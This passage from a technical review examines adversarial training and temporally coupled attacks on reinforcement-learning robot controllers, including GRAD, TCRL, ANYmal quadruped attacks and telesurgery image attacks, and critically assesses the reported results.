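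RARL did less well in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026), which simulated a quadrotor carrying a payload on a flexible cable. In the hard version of the test, the payload was twice as heavy and the cable twice as long as the normal maximum, and random forces and torques could be twice as large. The RARL policy crashed in 25 percent of runs and a policy trained with random variation crashed in 12 percent, while the paper's own method never crashed. In the runs without a crash, the root-mean-square tracking error was 15.2 centimetres for RARL and 9.4 centimetres for the paper's method.

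These crash rates are rough. The paper bases them on 20 episodes, although 12 percent of 20 isn't a whole number. If there were 20, a policy with a true crash rate of 14 percent would have a one in twenty chance of completing all of them without a crash. The test also has no attacker. The payload and cable stay the same throughout a run, and the forces and torques change at random from step to step.

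### A population of agents and attackers

Training an agent and an adversary in turns can produce a cycle in which each new policy beats the latest opponent but loses to an earlier one. Suppose a robot has to brace for a push from the left or the right, and falls if it braces on the wrong side. If the adversary pushes from the left, the robot learns to brace on the left. The adversary then learns to push from the right, the robot learns to brace on the right, and the adversary goes back to pushing from the left.

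The method of Liang and colleagues, called GRAD, avoids this by keeping the earlier policies. It adapts a general algorithm for large games, policy space response oracles:

1. Start with a small set of agent policies and a small set of attackers.
2. Play every agent against every attacker and record the average reward.
3. Find a random mixture for each side such that neither could do better by choosing differently from its own set.
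4. Train a new agent against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of agents.
5. Add both to their sets and return to step 2, until the new policies no longer gain anything.

In the bracing example, each side soon has both of its policies, and its best mixture uses them equally often. The agent then stays upright half the time whatever the attacker does, which is the most it can guarantee.

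GRAD's attackers obey the amplitude bound and rate limit of the running example, applied to a vector of false readings or action changes:

‖p(t)‖ ≤ M and ‖p(t+1) − p(t)‖ ≤ R.

R is usually a fifth of M, and in some of the smaller tasks a tenth.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium when each run has a finite number of steps and the players choose from a fixed number of discrete actions. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, and each round that falls short of an approximate equilibrium adds at least one new policy to a set, so the process must end. If each new policy comes within δ/4 of the best possible reply, and training stops when the two players' combined measured gain is below δ/2, their true combined gain is below δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/4 = δ.

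The robots in the experiments use continuous actions, so they have infinitely many policies and the proof doesn't apply. The proof also requires a finite number of possible observations, a condition the result doesn't state. Even with ten observations and two actions, there are 1,024 ways to assign an action to each observation, and in the worst case the algorithm has to try them all. No one knows whether a neural network trained by reinforcement learning comes within δ/4 of the best reply.

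### Results on five simulated robots

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on the MuJoCo tasks Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They trained each method with ten random seeds and reported the policy with the median result under attack, so that one lucky run would not decide the comparison. Under coupled observation attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45 percent higher than the strongest baseline's. On Humanoid, the task with the most joints, GRAD led by 40 percent under coupled action attacks and by 17 percent under uncoupled ones. When the attacker could change both observations and actions, subject to a rate limit, GRAD led by at least 10 percent on every task. Without an attack, it did about as well as the baselines.

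However, GRAD trained for longer than the baselines that alternate between training an agent and an attacker. It had 10 million steps on the three easier tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while those baselines had 2 million on easier tasks and 10 million on harder ones. One of them trained against the same kind of coupled attacker as GRAD, so training against such attacks doesn't fully explain GRAD's lead. The lead could come from the population, the longer training or both, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

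The policy networks of GRAD and the alternately trained baselines have a small memory of recent inputs, so in principle they can estimate a persistent disturbance and counteract it, as a disturbance observer does.

In a further test, Liang and colleagues applied the rate limit to the average perturbation over the last ten steps. If this means that each new perturbation must stay within a fifth of the amplitude bound from that average, a full reversal takes about 50 steps instead of ten. The average rewards were:

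| Task | Trained by turns with an attacker | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

WocaR-PPO estimates the worst-case reward during training without training an attacker. GRAD's average lead here is 19 percent, compared with 45 percent in the main test. On HalfCheetah, the lead is smaller than the typical variation between episodes.

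GRAD protects less well against some changes to the plant itself. When Liang and colleagues stiffened a leg joint on Hopper, GRAD's reward fell from 3,482 to 2,692. When they restricted an actuator in HalfCheetah's back, it fell from 6,047 to 1,369, a loss of 77 percent. The better of two methods designed for modelling errors scored even lower, at 1,143.

### How a tighter limit can strengthen an attack

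Liang and colleagues also varied the rate limit while keeping the victim's policy fixed. Against WocaR-PPO, the attack did the most harm when R was about 0.02. Relaxing the limit beyond that gave the attacker more freedom, but the policy's reward rose. GRAD's reward stayed roughly level.

Tightening the rate limit can't raise the worst case, so the likely explanation, as Liang and colleagues suggest, is that a learned attacker finds a strong attack more easily when it has fewer attacks to choose from. Suppose perturbations between −1 and 1 come in steps of 0.2, which gives 11 levels. Over 20 steps, an adversary with no rate limit has 11²⁰ possible sequences, or about 7 × 10²⁰. A rate limit of 0.2 per step leaves at most three choices at each step after the first, so there are at most 11 × 3¹⁹ sequences, or about 13 billion.

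The remaining sequences may also be better starting points, depending on the plant. An attacker that learns by reinforcement begins with nearly random perturbations and repeats those that reduced the reward. On the slow plant, the random walk that obeys both limits does more than twice as much damage as coin flips. An attacker with a rate limit therefore does more damage there before it has learned anything, and gets a clearer signal about which perturbations work. On the oscillating plant, the random walk does only a fifth as much damage as coin flips, so a rate limit should make learning harder.

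If a rate-limited attacker reduces a policy's reward further than an attacker with no rate limit, then the unlimited attacker failed to find a stronger attack that was available to it. Its score therefore overstates the policy's robustness, and the lower of the two scores is closer to the true worst case.

Liang and colleagues report that their learned action attacks did more harm than Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which earlier researchers had used to test policies. This is Gaussian noise passed through a simple filter so that each value stays close to the one before, and it does not depend on what the robot is doing. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. Strongly correlated noise comes close to the worst case on the slow plant but does little harm to the oscillating plant, so the size of the gap between the noise and the learned attacks on a robot would show which plant the robot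 resembles.

### Safety costs

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies temporally coupled attacks to constrained reinforcement learning, in which a policy must maximize reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. The cost rises when, for example, a robot crosses a boundary or breaks a speed limit.

Their attacker changes the observations, and its rate limit grows during the run:

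R(t) = R(t−1) + α‖p(t−1)‖

‖p(t) − p(t−1)‖ ≤ R(t).

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. The limit never falls, and larger perturbations make it grow faster. With an amplitude bound of 1, a starting limit of 0.2 and α = 0.1, an attacker at full amplitude raises the limit to 2 after 18 steps. From then on, the limit no longer constrains the attacker. To handle this limit as part of the dynamics, a designer has to include both R(t) and the current perturbation in the augmented state.

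The defence, also called TCRL, estimates the highest cost an attack could cause. It uses the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × expected value of [ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ],

where c is the immediate cost and Ω(s′) contains every action the policy might take in the next state s′ if its observation is wrong by up to the amplitude bound. The equation leaves out the rate limit, so the estimate covers the free adversary. It is still valid for a coupled attack, but may be too pessimistic. In the paper's formula for training the cost network, a minimum appears where this equation has a maximum. That would estimate the least harmful attack, but the accompanying pseudocode selects the worst action, so the minimum is probably a slip.

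TCRL also constrains the rewards the agent receives. It limits their autocorrelation over a recent window and how much the entropy of recent rewards, a measure of their spread, can change from step to step. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker uses past rewards to learn what the agent is trying to do, and that less predictable rewards make this harder. But the attacker in their tests uses the agent's own estimates of future reward and cost instead of learning from past rewards, so their tests don't evaluate this argument.

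### Random, uncoupled and coupled attacks compared

The experiments use two simulated robots, a ball and a car, on two tasks. In Circle, the robot moves around a hazardous zone, and in Run it moves fast between two boundaries. The average safety costs for a policy with no robust training were:

| Task | No attack | Random attack | Uncoupled attack that maximises cost | Coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
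| Ball-Circle | 7.78 | 7.16 | 76.36 | 75.44 |
| Ball-Run | 4.55 | 5.20 | 10.59 | 241.54 |
| Car-Circle | 0.18 | 0.22 | 25.58 | 2.72 |
| Car-Run | 0.00 | 54.52 | 282 | 30.78 |

The coupled attack did by far the most harm in Ball-Run, caused about the same cost as the uncoupled one in Ball-Circle, and did much less harm in Car-Circle. In Car-Run it did less harm than random perturbations. The figure of 282 is doubtful, since every other cost in the paper's table has two decimal places. If it should be 2.82, the coupled attack did more harm than the uncoupled one in two tasks instead of one.

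All the attackers had the same amplitude bound, so an uncoupled attacker could have used the coupled attack in Ball-Run and caused a cost of at least 241.54. The uncoupled attacker that tried to maximise cost reached only 10.59, and another, which tries to change the policy's action as much as possible, reached 48.98. These differences therefore reflect how well each attacker searches at least as much as they reflect coupling.

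The attackers also have different aims. The coupled attacker aims to lower the reward and raise the cost, with more weight on the reward, while the uncoupled one in the table aims only to raise the cost. In Car-Circle, the coupled attack reduced the reward from 175 to 151, whereas the uncoupled attack raised it to 197. This difference in aim may explain some of the difference in cost. Isolating the effect of coupling would require training the same attacker for the same aim with and without the rate limit.

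The Ball-Run results also show the risk of drawing conclusions from a single policy. A policy trained with random perturbations incurred a cost of 141.37 under the uncoupled attack and 140.37 under the coupled one. The large gap between the two attacks nearly disappeared, although the robot and the task were the same.

### Higher rewards under attack

TCRL had the lowest cost under the coupled attack in all four tasks. Its largest reported improvement was in Car-Run, where its cost was 0.18 and the policy trained with random perturbations had a cost of 34.52, about 190 times as high. In Car-Circle, TCRL's cost was 2.38, close to the 2.72 of the policy with no robust training.

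More surprisingly, TCRL earned more reward under the coupled attack than without any attack:

| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, coupled attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 669 | 709 | 0.00 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 1,032 | 1,155 | 0.00 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 161 | 177 | 0.00 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 760 | 900 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Xu and colleagues explain that the policy gives up some reward for safety under normal conditions, and that this caution helps it under attack. That could explain why the reward holds up, but not why it rises. A more direct explanation is that false readings make the policy less cautious. If the car seems to be moving more slowly than it is, the policy speeds up, which earns more reward and makes a violation more likely. This fits the results for the policy with no robust training, whose reward also rose in all four tasks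 when the uncoupled attacker tried only to raise the policy's cost.

The rise also means that the attack on TCRL failed at its main aim. The attacker tries to minimise the reward minus λ times the cost, with λ below 1. In Car-Run, this total was at least 899.7 under the attack, but would have been 760 if the observations had been left alone. Judged by these totals, the attacker would have done better not to attack in any of the four tasks. A stronger attack on TCRL therefore exists, and the low costs in the table are little evidence of how well the policy would withstand it.

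Xu and colleagues also tested the defence with parts removed. Without the worst-case cost estimate, the cost under the coupled attack rose to between 4.75 and 27.60. Without the two reward constraints, the reward fell by 51 to 155 points, but the cost fell to zero in Ball-Circle and Car-Run. The reward constraints seem to make the policy less conservative, and somewhat less safe in those two tasks.

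### Attacks on a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They began in simulation with a simple controller that walks without seeing the terrain. The attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each of two horizontal axes.

The comparison used four standard tests within the same limits: a constant push, pushes that change at random every two seconds, pushes of maximum force in random directions, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made it fall every time. Since the constant push didn't make the robot fall, persistence alone wasn't enough. In this respect the robot is more like the oscillating plant, which hardly moves under a constant push, than like the slow plant.

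People also found it hard to make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to try, using a joystick that could push the simulated robot and change some of its commands. Three succeeded, and their average times ranged from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. An attacker trained under similar restrictions took 1.38 seconds.

Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller, which a team had used in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The attacker could give false readings of the body's orientation, change the commanded speed and, in simulation only, push the feet. An unrestricted learned attacker tends to jump between its extreme values, like the worst disturbances in Bulgakov's problem. Real estimation errors rarely do this, so they limited each change to a tenth of the maximum value per 0.02-second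 step, which means a full reversal takes at least 0.4 seconds. They also penalised attacker networks whose output reacts too sharply to the robot's state. Both the jerky and the smooth attacks caused failures in simulation, but the paper doesn't compare how large each had to be to do so.

No single kind of interference could make this robot fall within the chosen limits, but any two combined could. Shi and colleagues tested the real robot with false orientation readings and changed commands. It lost its balance when the orientation error could reach 3 degrees but not when the limit was 2, and the simulation gave the same results. The robot's orientation estimate can be wrong by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground, so the attack is unusual for the timing of the error and its combination with changed commands rather than for the error's size.

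When Shi and colleagues trained the attacker only to reduce the walking controller's training reward, the robot walked badly but didn't fall, because that reward depends largely on walking at the commanded speed. To make the robot fall, they had to reward the attacker for falls and for signs of instability. GRAD's attackers also minimise the agent's training reward, so GRAD's scores may not reflect how easily its robots can be made to fall.

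Shi and colleagues also used the learned attacker to retrain the competition controller, substituting it for random perturbations in 5 percent of cases. New attackers then failed to make the robot fall, in simulation or in real-world tests, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The retrained controller followed its commanded speed almost as accurately as before, and its average error changed by at most 0.008 metres per second.

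A failed attack doesn't rule out other weaknesses. In an experiment with the simple controller, Shi and colleagues first allowed sideways pushes in only one direction. After they retrained the controller against these pushes, a new attacker succeeded by pushing mainly the other way. This resembles the bracing example above, except that the first attacker was not allowed to push in the second direction.

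### Attackers with memory and attackers that wait

An attacker can also coordinate its perturbations over time without a rate limit. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a record of past states and perturbations, and lets it use patterns of different lengths in that record. This attacker reduced rewards by about 3 percent more than earlier attackers that learn from future rewards but keep no such record. The theory of linear plants would suggest a small gain, because in the H-infinity game an adversary that sees the whole state produces strongly correlated disturbances without remembering any of them. Memory should help more when the attacker sees only part of the state, or when the victim's policy has a memory.

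Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, instead have the attacker act at only a few steps. They argue that a persistent attack wastes effort when the robot is stable, and that the policy can easily detect it and so learns to move cautiously all the time instead of correcting its real weaknesses. Their attacker incurs a fixed penalty for each step on which it interferes, which limits how often it does so, much as the γ² penalty in the H-infinity game limits the disturbance's energy. The attack can switch on and off abruptly, so its rate of change isn't limited.

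Policies trained this way ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which crossed difficult terrain and followed fast whole-body movements. Zhang and colleagues used the attacker only during training, so the hardware trials tested the policies under real conditions but not under attack.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports 620 physical trials of surgical robot policies on phantoms (artificial stand-ins for tissue). The attacks altered the camera images in ways that looked like natural changes in appearance over time, and reduced the success rate by 61 percent on average. That average covers attackers with different amounts of information about the policy, so it doesn't measure how much the coordination over time contributed. The attackers had access to the policy's internal parameters, which is realistic for openly released policies but not for all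 others. Human observers took seconds to notice an attack. Training on attacked images protected the policies only partially and made them substantially less successful when there was no attack.
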